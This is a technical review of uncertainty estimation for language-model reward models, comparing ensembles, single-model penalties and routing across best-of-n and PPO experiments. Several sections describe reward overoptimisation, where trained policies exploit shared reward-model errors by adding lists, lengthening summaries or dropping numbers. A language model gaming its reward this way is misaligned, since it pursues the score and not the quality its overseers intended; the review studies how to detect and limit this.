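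The heads may be unreliable on reasoning even though their margin variance there is tiny. If two responses are almost identical, such as a program and a copy with one bug, every head will give a small margin, and small margins cannot vary much. A variance of 0.09 might still be large compared with the margins. Banerjee and colleagues also do not compare these variances with the heads' errors, so we cannot tell whether the heads are wrong where they differ.

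### Confident choices, right and wrong

*RewardUQ* (February 2026) compares four ways to estimate uncertainty. The first two are the ensembles of 20 small heads and of eight low-rank adapters. The third uses dropout. Its score is based on how much more likely a response is under a fine-tuned language model than under the original, and this score varies across 20 random dropout patterns. The fourth is a Bayesian linear head, which has no ensemble members. Its uncertainty grows as a response's internal state gets further from those the training pairs cover.

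Each method gives every response an interval, which is the response's score plus or minus a multiple of the uncertainty in that score. *RewardUQ* calls a choice confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. The confident-true rate is the share of all pairs on which the choice is confident and right, and the confident-false rate is the share on which it is confident and wrong. If a method chooses rightly on 80 of 100 pairs, and is confident on 50 of those 80 and on 5 of the other 20, its confident-true rate is 50 per cent and its confident-false rate is 5 per cent.

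These rates depend heavily on offsets. For the small heads and for dropout, each score's interval extends two standard deviations on each side. The average score variance that Banerjee and colleagues found on chat gives a standard deviation of about 2.05, so the average margin would have to exceed 8.2 to count as confident, although two standard deviations of the margin itself are only about 3.1. This is one reason *RewardUQ* uses a loss term that centres the ensembles' scores.

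*RewardUQ* trained the methods on three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs each and tested them on RewardBench. The Bayesian head led in most settings, but the small heads beat it after training on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. Some runs started from general Qwen 3 models, and others from versions already fine-tuned as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. Starting from these reward models raised both accuracy and the confident-true rate.

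The benefit was greatest for methods that keep the backbone frozen. The small heads and the Bayesian head can only use distinctions already present in the backbone's representations. If the backbone represents a good and a bad response almost identically, neither the score nor the uncertainty can separate them. Adapters and the dropout method change the network's internal representation, so starting from a general model hurt them less, and in that setting they outperformed the frozen-backbone methods.

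Larger models brought diminishing returns, because the confident-false rate fell more slowly than the confident-true rate rose. Most methods had an expected calibration error below 0.10. *RewardUQ* also checks the probability bounds implied by the intervals, by measuring how far observed frequencies fall outside them. This error was typically below 0.04, although it rose sharply for small heads on the general model with 32 billion parameters. However, a low error does not show that the bounds are useful, because bounds of 0 and 1 on every pair would have zero error.

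The confident-true and confident-false rates do not isolate the effect of disagreement, because a choice can count as confident due to a large margin or a small uncertainty. If the uncertainty were the same for every response, a choice would count as confident whenever its margin exceeded a fixed threshold.

### Whether disagreement adds to the margin

The members' probabilities tend to spread most near a margin of zero, because the sigmoid is steepest there, and wrong choices are also most common there. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) analyse this effect in *S-EPOA*, a paper about training simulated robots from human preferences. They assume that each member's score is the true value plus independent Gaussian noise of constant variance. The variance of the predicted probabilities then rises, approximately, as the true gap between the two options shrinks. In their experiments with people,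 small gaps also led to more labelling mistakes.

Suppose an ensemble has two members whose margins are always 0.5 above and 0.5 below the mean. The standard deviation of the margins is 0.5 on every pair. If the mean probability is calibrated, it also gives the share of wrong choices:

| Mean margin | Members' probabilities | Variance of probabilities | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 and 0.62 | 0.0150 | 50% |
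| 1 | 0.62 and 0.82 | 0.0095 | 28% |
| 2 | 0.82 and 0.92 | 0.0028 | 13% |
| 3 | 0.92 and 0.97 | 0.0005 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.97 and 0.99 | 0.0001 | 2% |

With 100 pairs in each row, ranking the pairs by variance gives an AUROC of 0.80. Accuracy falls from 98 per cent where the variance is lowest to 50 per cent where it is highest. Yet the members' disagreement adds nothing to this result, because ranking the pairs by the size of the mean margin gives the same order.

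Real disagreement could still be more informative than this. Formenti and colleagues provide the closest comparison. They ranked the choices on the same held-out pairs by three measures, including how close the ensemble's mean probability is to 0.5 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the entropy-based measure of disagreement in Bernardino and Aparicio's simulation.

| Measure | AUROC | Wrong choices in the top tenth |
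|---|---|---|
| Closeness of the mean probability to 0.5 | 0.707 | 47.5% |
| Variance of the members' probabilities | 0.670 | 40.6% |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.654 | 39.7% |

The mean probability alone was the best guide to errors. Checking the tenth of pairs with a mean probability closest to one half would catch 19.5 per cent of all errors, compared with 16.7 per cent for the tenth with the highest variance. This is what we would expect if variance were mostly a noisy substitute for a small margin. Disagreement may still add something, since a measure that is weaker alone can improve a better one.

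If the search described above used closeness as its target, the Follower could maximise it by copying the Leader's answer, since every member gives a probability of 0.5 when the two responses are identical. Copying would not maximise disagreement, because the variance across members would be zero. Disagreement may therefore be the better objective for generating pairs, even if it is the worse measure for finding errors in a fixed set.

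A fair test would recalibrate the ensemble on separate data, group the test pairs by recalibrated probability and split each group at its median disagreement. Among pairs with a probability of about 0.73, about 27 per cent of the ensemble's choices should be wrong. If both halves of that group have this error rate, disagreement adds nothing there, but if the rates are 20 and 34 per cent, it adds a lot. Formenti and colleagues evaluate each measure separately, and Gleave and Irving correlate disagreement with error without holding the margin fixed, so neither study shows whether disagreement adds information beyond the recalibrated probability.

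Formenti and colleagues' held-out set would be large enough for this test. If they divided it into ten groups by margin and halved each group, the difference in error rate between two halves would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a difference of 3 or 4 points would stand out. The same test would also work for uncertainty scores from a single model, such as Xu and colleagues'.

Two details could distort the result. Averaging probabilities gives a different result from averaging margins, and it already lowers confidence where members disagree. A test that holds the mean probability fixed would measure what disagreement adds beyond this effect, while one that holds the mean margin fixed would include it. The spread of margins can also mislead if members use different scales. If one member's margins are always twice another's, they might be 1 and 2 on a hard pair and 4 and 8 on an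 easy one. The standard deviation is then four times as large on the easy pair, although the members rank all pairs identically. Giving each member its own temperature before computing the spread would remove this distortion.

The confound probably affects the older result too. For a small error d in the margin, the Kullback-Leibler divergence that Gleave and Irving use is about p(1 − p)d²/2, which is nearly three times as large when the probability p is 0.5 as when it is 0.9. Their measures of error and disagreement would therefore both be larger on close pairs even if the margins' errors and spread did not depend on the pair. Some of the correlation of 0.36 may come from the shape of the sigmoid.

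### Disagreement among people

A choice that goes against a label is not always a model error, because another labeller might have agreed with the model. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often labellers disagreed in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two of the datasets that Halpern and colleagues used. They counted a pair as diverging if labellers preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. This was true of 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2.

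Most of these disagreements were not mistakes. Zhang and colleagues examined samples by hand and assigned each pair one or more causes. The most common cause was how much detail labellers preferred, which contributed to 38 per cent of diverging pairs in MultiPref and 44 per cent in HelpSteer2. Other causes included formatting, ambiguous prompts, and whether or how to refuse a request. Errors in the responses, which labellers may miss or weigh differently, contributed to only 14 per cent of diverging pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2.

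A well-calibrated reward model should give a pair a probability near 0.5 when opinion is evenly split, but the reward models in the study usually did not. One, trained on HelpSteer2's average ratings, scored pairs with strong disagreement more like pairs with agreement than like ties. Its average margin was 1.57 points where people agreed on the better response, 1.34 where they strongly disagreed, and 0.86 where most people called the pair a tie.

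Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a small margin could identify pairs on which people strongly disagreed. For the six kinds of single-score reward model, the AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance. Training on every labeller's judgment instead of the majority's did not help. A margin near zero may therefore be a useful sign that a choice is wrong, but not that people disagree about it.

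Models that predict a distribution of scores did better. One predicts a mean and a variance for each response, and is trained on the full range of labellers' answers, including ties and strong preferences. It reached an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, with about the same pair accuracy as the ordinary models. Another predicts how many labellers would give a response each rating from 1 to 5, and treats the response as divisive if ratings of 1 and 5 both have high probabilities. It reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2, with slightly lower pair accuracy.

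The variance in these models describes aleatoric uncertainty, so an ensemble's disagreement would not necessarily identify the same pairs. If every member learns from majority labels, all of them may give a probability of 0.95 to a response that only 55 per cent of people prefer. They would still choose the response that most people prefer, but their probability would be far too high.

Pairs like this make disagreement look worse in tests with one human label per pair, because they add apparent errors that no measure of epistemic uncertainty should be expected to predict. Gleave and Irving's oracle avoids the problem by supplying the true probability for each pair. Formenti and colleagues' 11 verdicts per pair help to separate near-ties from clear preferences, but they all come from one language model, so they measure that model's consistency and not how much people differ. On human data,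 separating these apparent errors from real ones takes several labellers per pair. Even four may not be enough, because all four will agree one time in eight on a pair that splits the population evenly.

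## Best-of-n and training experiments

An ensemble can improve best-of-n through averaging, a disagreement penalty, or both. Headline results often compare a penalised ensemble with a single reward model, which attributes the gain from averaging to the penalty. The plain mean of the same members is a fairer baseline.

### Five small reward models and a gold model

In 2023, Coste and colleagues tested whether ensembles of reward models prevent overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stops improving and then falls. To measure quality on millions of responses, they used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead of people. A 1.4-billion-parameter language model wrote pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled the better response in each pair. They trained five small reward models on these labels. In the main experiment,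 each model had 44 million parameters and started from the same pretrained network, and the models differed only in random seed.

Human labellers often disagree, so Coste and colleagues also made a noisy version of the dataset by mislabelling 25 per cent of the pairs. They compared the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty with the average result from using each of the five members alone.

They sampled up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, far more than a practical system would use, to show how quality changes over a wide range of n. They needed no new samples for smaller values of n, because one can average over all the smaller batches within a large one. With four responses and n = 2, for example, there are six possible pairs. The top-scoring response is chosen from three of them, the next from two and the third from one, so the expected quality at n = 2 is the average of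 their gold scores weighted by 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

All three rules raised the final gold score over single models, by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and up to about 75 per cent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, however, the mean overoptimised, so the gold score of its choices eventually fell as n grew. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no such fall up to n = 12,500.

These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is 75 per cent, but if the gold model added 1 to every score, the same improvement would be a rise from 1.4 to 1.7, or 21 per cent. Win rates avoid this problem. At n = 12,500 with noisy labels, the ensemble's choice had a higher gold score than a single model's choice on the following percentages of prompts:

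| Size of each reward model | Mean | Variance penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million parameters | 57.7 | 61.3 | 3.6 |
| 44 million parameters | 57.8 | 58.2 | 0.4 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 72.3 | 73.8 | 1.5 |

An ensemble no better than a single model would win 50 per cent of the time. Measured from that baseline, averaging supplied about two thirds of the total gain for the smallest models and about 95 per cent for the other two sizes. The win rates vary by about one point depending on which of the five single models is the opponent, so the penalty's gain is clearly larger than this variation only for the smallest models.

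The mean overoptimised with the 44-million-parameter models and still won almost as often as the penalised score. The penalty may have prevented a few very bad choices, which would have little effect on the win rate because a narrow loss and a disastrous one count the same.

An ensemble also helps because it is hard to tell in advance which single reward model is safe to optimise against. In one set of five reward models, the one with the highest loss on held-out pairs did not lead to overoptimisation, while others with lower losses did. Results improved noticeably when the ensemble grew from three members to four, but hardly at all from four to five.

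### The penalty during training

Coste and colleagues also trained the language model against each kind of score with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The disagreement penalty mattered more here than in best-of-n. With noisy labels and the smallest reward models, the language model trained on the mean won 50.8 per cent of comparisons with those trained on single reward models, while the one trained with the variance penalty won 59.0 per cent. With the largest reward models, the figures were 56.2 and 63.1 per cent. The standard deviations are about 3.5 points, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the variance penalty scored higher at both scales.

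A likely reason is that best-of-n chooses among responses the original language model would write anyway, whereas training can move the model towards new kinds of response. When the language model was trained on the ensemble's mean reward with noisy labels, the variance among its members grew to about 2.5 times the initial value. With a variance penalty, the variance grew by about 20 per cent.

The disagreement penalty alone did not eliminate overoptimisation in training. PPO usually also penalises drift from the original language model, and a small drift penalty of 0.01 eliminated overoptimisation when combined with either the minimum or the variance penalty. A single reward model needed a drift penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final quality.

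### Different pretraining runs

Eisenstein and colleagues reached less favourable conclusions a few months later. They used human labels and trained 25 reward models per task and model size, so they could compare ensembles whose members come from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members differ only in the fine-tuning seed. Their best-of-n tasks were summarising Reddit posts and continuing a dialogue as a helpful assistant.

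The reward models differed more than their accuracy on labelled pairs suggested. On summaries, the largest models had an average pair accuracy of 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each chose the best of 16 summaries, they picked the same one 40 per cent of the time if they came from different pretraining runs and 57 per cent if they came from the same pretraining run, compared with 6 per cent expected by chance.

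When a reward model chooses the best of n responses, other reward models can be used to estimate how much it overstates the gain. With 64 summaries per post, a reward model scored its own choice 2.21 points above an average summary. Reward models from the same pretraining run put the gain at 1.96 points, and those from other runs put it at 1.68. The gain was therefore about a quarter smaller when models with different pretraining scored the same choice. When the models differed only in the fine-tuning seed, the drop was less than half as large. These figures do not include errors that all 25 models learned from the same labels.

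To evaluate the choices, Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model trained on the same human labels. The table gives win rates in per cent against the language model without best-of-n, for five-member ensembles of the largest reward models, with 64 summaries or 32 dialogue responses per prompt:

| Rule | Summaries, fine-tuning seeds differ | Summaries, pretraining differs | Dialogue, fine-tuning seeds differ | Dialogue, pretraining differs |
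|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3 | 85.3 | 77.9 | 77.9 |
| Mean | 87.3 | 90.0 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2 | 89.5 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| Median | 86.7 | 88.9 | 79.0 | 79.8 |
| Minimum | 86.8 | 88.3 | 78.8 | 79.2 |

On summaries, averaging reward models with different fine-tuning seeds gained 2.0 points, and also varying the pretraining run gained another 2.7. The plain mean scored best in every column. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean lowered the score only slightly on summaries, but on dialogue it removed most of the ensemble's advantage when only the fine-tuning seeds differed.

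The penalty worked better with smaller reward models. Across three model sizes, two tasks and two kinds of ensemble, it beat the mean in 3 of 12 comparisons, all on summaries and none with the largest models. When the ensemble members came from different pretraining runs, the penalty's effect on summaries was +1.0 points for the smallest models and −0.3 and −0.5 for the two larger sizes. On dialogue, the effects were −0.4, −1.3 and −1.9. The coefficient may explain part of this. Eisenstein and colleagues always subtracted one standard deviation, whereas Coste and colleagues tried several coefficients and reported the best one.

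The main evaluator learned from the same labels as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for the largest reward models using PaLM 2 as the evaluator, a language model that had not been trained on those labels. Single reward models were again significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks. Ensembles that varied the pretraining run were significantly better than those that varied only the fine-tuning seed on summaries, but not on dialogue.

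### Errors that every member shares

The less favourable conclusions come mainly from reinforcement learning. In the dialogue data, about 8 per cent of responses contained a list, and the share was similar among preferred and rejected responses, so the labels did not obviously favour lists. Yet after training against the ensemble's mean, the language model put lists in about 50 per cent of its responses. Training against three of the five members individually had much the same effect.

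The reward models in the ensemble shared different errors on the other tasks. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied from the post. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model to write factually accurate news summaries, it wrote shorter ones with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. The reward models all rewarded these changes, so their disagreement did little to reveal the errors.

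Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Best-of-n can select lists the language model already writes, but it can't make the model write more of them. If the model wrote lists 8 per cent of the time on every prompt, more than 99 per cent of batches of 64 responses would contain at least one, so a shared preference for lists could affect best-of-n too. The 50 per cent figure, however, comes only from training.

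The smallest reward models show how far an ensemble can fall short in training. On dialogue, Eisenstein and colleagues halved the drift penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 and measured the evaluator's score:

| Score used for training | Drift penalty 0.05 | Drift penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Mean, fine-tuning seeds differ | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Mean minus standard deviation, fine-tuning seeds differ | 1.59 | 0.24 |
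| Mean, pretraining differs | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Mean minus standard deviation, pretraining differs | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Every score fell, so no ensemble prevented overoptimisation. The disagreement penalty helped slightly when the ensemble members shared a pretraining run and hurt when they did not. Coste and colleagues used small members that shared a pretraining run, the setting where the penalty looked best here.

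The source of the labels probably explains more of the difference between the two studies. In the experiments of Coste and colleagues, the gold model both labelled the training data and evaluated the results. If the gold model overrates lists or long answers, those preferences count as true quality, and an ensemble that learns them makes no error. The remaining errors come from limited data, small networks and the added label noise, and are more likely to vary between seeds. Human labels also contain systematic biases that every ensemble member can learn.

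The studies also applied different amounts of optimisation pressure. Coste and colleagues tracked quality throughout each training run, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained roughly to convergence at every drift penalty, which gives the language model more time to find the reward models' errors. Eisenstein and colleagues also read the outputs for specific failures instead of relying only on a score. PaLM 2's judgements of the trained models showed more overoptimisation than those of the evaluator that shared the ensembles' labels.

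### An audit with checkable answers

Experiments on school mathematics problems don't need a gold model, because a program can check the final answer. Afrin and Shihab used problems from GSM8K to compare rules for combining five reward models, which they call judges. Three are versions of DeBERTa, a small language model, and the other two use Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B. SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million parameters, wrote 32 candidate solutions to each problem. Afrin and Shihab fitted the rules on one set of problems and tested them on another 120.

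To separate the number of judges from their identity, Afrin and Shihab tested all 31 possible combinations of the five. These are the differences in the share of problems on which the chosen solution was correct:

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of five judges, compared with the average single judge | +0.028 | 0.003 to 0.058 |
| Weighted rules, compared with the mean | +0.008 | −0.017 to 0.042 |
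| CARE, compared with the mean | −0.008 | −0.050 to 0.033 |
| Best single judge, compared with the mean | −0.025 | −0.067 to 0.008 |

CARE is a statistical method that tries to estimate and remove the judges' shared errors. The best single judge is the one that did best on the separate problems. Afrin and Shihab also tested the minimum and a disagreement penalty, and no rule reliably beat the plain mean.

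Selecting by the mean gave a correct solution on only 12 of the 120 problems, and a difference of 0.008 is a single problem. Only about 3 per cent of SmolLM2's solutions were correct. On 76 problems none of the 32 candidates was correct, so the choice of rule could matter only on the other 44.

The audit therefore supports a modest benefit from averaging but provides little evidence about the penalty. The interval for the weighted rules includes both a small loss and an improvement of four percentage points over the mean, a relative gain of about 40 per cent. A stronger language model that solved perhaps a third of the problems would give far more cases in which one rule succeeds and another fails.

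The audit gave a clearer result on how far the chosen response's score overstates its quality. Using five judges instead of one reduced this overstatement by 0.107 (interval 0.080 to 0.139). Covariance weighting, which chooses the judges' weights to minimise the variance of the combined error, was the only rule that did no worse than the mean on this measure.

Averaging several judges can reduce overstatement much more than it improves the choice of response. In an earlier audit with 200 test prompts and two language models, Afrin and Shihab compared one judge with the average of four. Overstatement in the winning score fell by 33 per cent for one language model and 46 per cent for the other, but the loss in quality relative to the best candidate fell by only 10 and 16 per cent. The comparison is only descriptive, because the single judge was always the same DeBERTa model.

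That audit measured quality with a held-out reward model. In a further test, Afrin and Shihab had two held-out reward models from different families score the same responses. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so a selection rule could look good or bad on open-ended prompts depending on which one served as the gold model. The same concern applies to the gold models in the 2023 experiments, which is a reason to give more weight to results that hold under two unrelated evaluators.

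### Cautious best-of-n with one reward model

A system can also penalise uncertain responses without an ensemble. In their 2026 experiments, Yu and colleagues penalised each response by a multiple of a small predictor network's error in reproducing the reward model's features. Because this method does not average several reward models, any improvement must come from the penalty.

They trained the predictor on a language model's own answers to GSM8K problems, without any correctness labels. The language model was Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and n went up to 512. They then tested the method on new GSM8K problems, on the harder mathematics of MATH-500, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the best n, followed by accuracy at n = 512:

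| Rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

Ordinary best-of-n overoptimised on all three, and the penalty reduced the damage in each case. Yu and colleagues report relative gains of 4.2 and 15.5 per cent on GSM8K. The larger gain compares the penalised score at its best n with the unpenalised score at n = 512. When both are measured at n = 512, the gain is 9.6 percentage points.

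Most surprisingly, choosing the response with the smallest prediction error and ignoring the reward (last row) was better than the combined rule on two of the three tests and nearly as good on GSM8K. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that typical responses were a good choice on these tasks than that the penalty corrects the reward.

The best weight on GSM8K supports the same conclusion. Yu and colleagues put the reward and the penalty on a common scale, then varied the penalty's share of the combined score. A share of 0.8 worked best, leaving 0.2 for the reward. The shrinkage argument would justify moving an uncertain score towards the average, but this rule uses the reward for little more than breaking ties.

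An example shows why favoring typical responses helped. The language model had to give its final answer in a fixed format, and on one problem the reward model gave the highest score of 1,000 responses to a long, wrong answer that ignored the format. The penalty moved that answer down to 996th place. Typical answers followed the format, so their features were easy to predict. Favoring typical responses could do harm on tasks that have no required format or where the best response is unusual.

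The predictor needs to reproduce the reward model's features well on ordinary responses but poorly on unusual ones, because its errors are used to flag unusual responses. Larger predictors had about half the error of smaller ones but led to less accurate choices at the largest n, with accuracies of 78.4 to 80.2 per cent compared with 81.3 to 82.2 per cent. The choice of features also matters. When Yu and colleagues trained the predictor to reproduce the output of a random network instead, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9 per cent.

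Other methods limit how far best-of-n departs from the language model's usual responses without estimating uncertainty for each response. Yu and colleagues discuss two from 2025. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* keeps the distribution of chosen responses close to the model's original one. Yu and colleagues say its results do not deteriorate as n grows, but it has difficulty beating ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* uses a different measure of distance, and they say it gives only a limited improvement.

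The simplest precaution is to choose n using held-out prompts. On GSM8K, that alone would recover most of the accuracy that ordinary best-of-n loses by n = 512, and it would also save computation. Ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3 per cent, while the penalised score reached 82.6.

### A single-model penalty in training

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, apply a similar idea to PPO. Their estimate needs no second network. Let e be the list of numbers that the reward model's last layer produces for a response. The uncertainty is

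b × √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e),

where b is a constant and the matrix M sums the products e eᵀ over all responses in the training data, plus a small constant on its diagonal. It is large when e points in a direction that few training responses cover.

Suppose e has two components and M is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, because the training responses varied mostly along the first component. A response with e = (1, 0) then has an uncertainty of 0.1b, and one with e = (0, 1) has an uncertainty of b. Comparisons give a reward model information only about differences between responses, so a direction can be common in the training data even if the labels provide no information about it. The formula would then understate the uncertainty.

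Zhang and colleagues compared this estimate with the disagreement among three reward models, using a 13-billion-parameter gold model as the reference. The estimate came from a single 7-billion-parameter reward model, and the three ensemble members had 3 billion parameters each, so the total sizes were similar. As training widened the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score, the single-model estimate rose steadily. The ensemble's disagreement followed the gap less closely, especially on summaries, and using five members did not fix this.

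They then trained reward models on human preferences and used the uncertainty to penalise individual responses during PPO. GPT-4 and human labellers together compared the resulting language models, with ties allowed. The single-model penalty won 33.5 per cent of dialogue comparisons against ordinary PPO and lost 27.0 per cent. On summaries it won 50 per cent and lost 30 per cent. The dialogue percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 prompts. With that many prompts, a lead of 67 wins to 54 could easily be chance, though the larger lead on summaries is more convincing.

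The single-model penalty also beat a penalised ensemble of three smaller reward models, by 39.5 to 31.0 per cent on dialogue and 64 to 26 on summaries. But the larger model may have won because it scores responses better, so the result doesn't show that its uncertainty estimate is better than disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues prefer to penalise the average reward over many responses, because penalising each response separately can be too pessimistic. For example, if one weight in the last layer is too high, the reward model may overrate response A and underrate response B; if the weight is too low, the errors are reversed. Separate penalties lower both scores, although no value of that weight makes both too high. Their method looks for the single set of plausible weights that gives the lowest average reward, so such errors partly cancel.

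This method beat the penalty on individual responses by 36.0 to 24.5 per cent on dialogue and 67 to 30 per cent on summaries. But it also rewards the language model for improving on a set of reference answers. On summaries, the full method beat a version without reference answers by 74 to 17 per cent, so the references probably account for much of its advantage there.

### What an ensemble costs

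The number of reward-model runs is the number of candidates times the number of members, unless the members share a backbone. For best-of-32, the costs are:

| Method | Runs to score 32 responses | Models in memory |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 32 | One |
| Five separate reward models | 160 | Five |
| Five low-rank adapters on one backbone | 160 | One, plus small adapters |
| Five heads on one backbone | 32 | One, plus small heads |
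| One reward model with a predictor | 32, plus 32 runs of the predictor | One, plus the predictor |
| One reward model with last-layer uncertainty | 32, plus a small matrix calculation each | One, plus one matrix |

Heads save both memory and scoring time, while adapters save only memory because each one changes the computation inside the backbone. The predictor method also needs features from the reward model's early layers. The scoring run already computes these, so the system can reuse them, although Yu and colleagues count computing them as a further run.

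The compute needed to generate and score responses grows in proportion to n. Coste and colleagues' experiment at n = 12,500 involved 12.5 million responses. Scoring these with a five-member ensemble would take 62.5 million reward model runs, plus 12.5 million runs of the gold model. Generating and scoring the responses took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs, even though most of the reward models were tiny.

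The alternative use of the same computation is one larger reward model. The results of Eisenstein and colleagues allow a rough comparison, because the cost of a scoring run is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. The ensembles here use the plain mean and different pretraining runs:

| Reward models | Total parameters | Win rate on summaries | Win rate on dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five with 220 million parameters | 1.1 billion | 72.1 | 75.2 |
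| One with 770 million parameters | 0.77 billion | 79.2 | 75.9 |
| Five with 770 million parameters | 3.9 billion | 85.0 | 79.2 |
| One with 3 billion parameters | 3 billion | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Five with 3 billion parameters | 15 billion | 90.0 | 81.6 |

A single larger model beat an ensemble of five smaller ones in three of the four matched comparisons, and scoring with it took less compute. The ensemble won only on dialogue at the larger scale, by 1.3 points. When the five 770-million-parameter members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, the ensemble's win rates on the two tasks were 81.4 and 77.6 per cent, both lower than those of the single 3-billion-parameter model.

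Afrin and Shihab found a similar pattern on GSM8K with eight candidates per problem. On problems with at least one correct candidate, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B ranked a correct one first 73 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for one built on Mistral 7B and 62 per cent for an ensemble of much smaller DeBERTa models. An ensemble makes most sense when a larger reward model is unavailable, or when the largest available one is still not good enough, as in the last row of the table.

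The compute needed for training depends on where the variety among reward models comes from. Five fine-tuning runs take little compute compared with pretraining, but Eisenstein and colleagues had to pretrain 15 models to get five at each of three sizes. They have released these models, which helps researchers more than developers who need current ones. Combining existing pretrained models from different families avoids the extra pretraining but does not guarantee independent errors. The four judges, for example, were worth only about 1.5 independent ones.

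## Experiments on routing and labelling

A system can send the pairs that its reward model judges unreliably to a better source, such as a slower language model or a human labeller. The system then uses the uncertainty estimate only to choose which of the two judges each pair. Accuracy on the pairs sent away changes by the source's accuracy on them minus the reward model's, so there is no gain from sending pairs that the source judges as poorly as the reward model does.

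### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

In October 2025, Xu and colleagues tested this kind of routing with their pairwise model, which is one network and not an ensemble. They fine-tuned it from Llama 3.1 8B on 6,766 labelled pairs and measured a new pair's distance from those pairs with a method called the spectral-normalized Gaussian process:

1. The network reads the prompt and both responses. Its state at the last token is a list of 4,096 numbers, h. A constraint on the last layer's weights helps to keep unlike pairs apart in h.
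2. A fixed random transformation turns h into a list of features, φ, each of which is the cosine of a random combination of the numbers in h. A weighted sum of these features, with learned weights, gives the margin.
3. After training, one more pass over the training pairs adds up p(1 − p)φφᵀ, where p is the predicted probability for each pair. The inverse of this sum, with a small constant added to its diagonal, is the matrix Σ.
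4. The uncertainty of a new pair is u = √(1 + 10 φᵀΣφ). It is close to 1 if the training data contain many pairs with similar features, and larger if they contain few.
5. If u is above a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons before it answers, judges the pair. Otherwise the sign of the margin decides.

The router therefore ignores the size of the margin. Xu and colleagues compared it with a router that sent the same number of randomly drawn pairs to DeepSeek-R1. These are the accuracies in per cent, averaged over each benchmark's four categories:

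| Threshold for u | RewardBench, share sent | Uncertain pairs | Random pairs | RM-Bench, share sent | Uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No routing | 0% | 87.3 | 87.3 | 0% | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| 1.45 | 1.9% | 88.0 | 87.2 | 2.0% | 68.7 | 68.5 |
| 1.40 | 9.2% | 89.2 | 87.5 | 10.7% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| 1.35 | 24.1% | 90.6 | 88.2 | 26.7% | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| 1.30 | 42.5% | 91.6 | 89.1 | 44.1% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
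| Judge decides all | 100% | 92.3 | 92.3 | 100% | 88.1 | 88.1 |

On RewardBench, uncertainty-based routing with 1,270 judge calls achieved 86 per cent of the improvement that 2,985 calls would bring, compared with 36 per cent for random routing. On RM-Bench, the gain at the 1.40 threshold implies that DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than the pairwise model by roughly 34 points on the uncertain pairs and 19 points on randomly chosen pairs.

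DeepSeek-R1 also took longer to judge uncertain pairs, but the router still saved time. On RewardBench it reached 89.2 per cent in 245 seconds, while random routing took 541 seconds to reach 89.1 per cent.

The experiments lack a comparison with sending the pairs with the smallest margins to the judge. This baseline is much stronger than random routing and requires no uncertainty estimate. In tests by Formenti and colleagues, closeness to a probability of 0.5 predicted errors better than disagreement did.

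Part of the benefit may also come from recognising each pair's subject. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 95.7 per cent of RM-Bench's mathematics pairs, compared with 59.5 per cent for the pairwise model, but the two were almost equally accurate on safety. Sending DeepSeek-R1 all the mathematics and programming pairs and no others would give an average accuracy of 85.5 per cent, though it would require more judge calls.

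An ensemble could replace u with the variance of its members' margins, in which prompt offsets cancel. The rest of the system would work unchanged, but the accuracies in the table might not carry over. If all members made the same mistake on an unfamiliar pair, the pair would stay with the ensemble, whereas u would be large. Members can also disagree about a familiar kind of pair because its labels are noisy.

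### Routing during training

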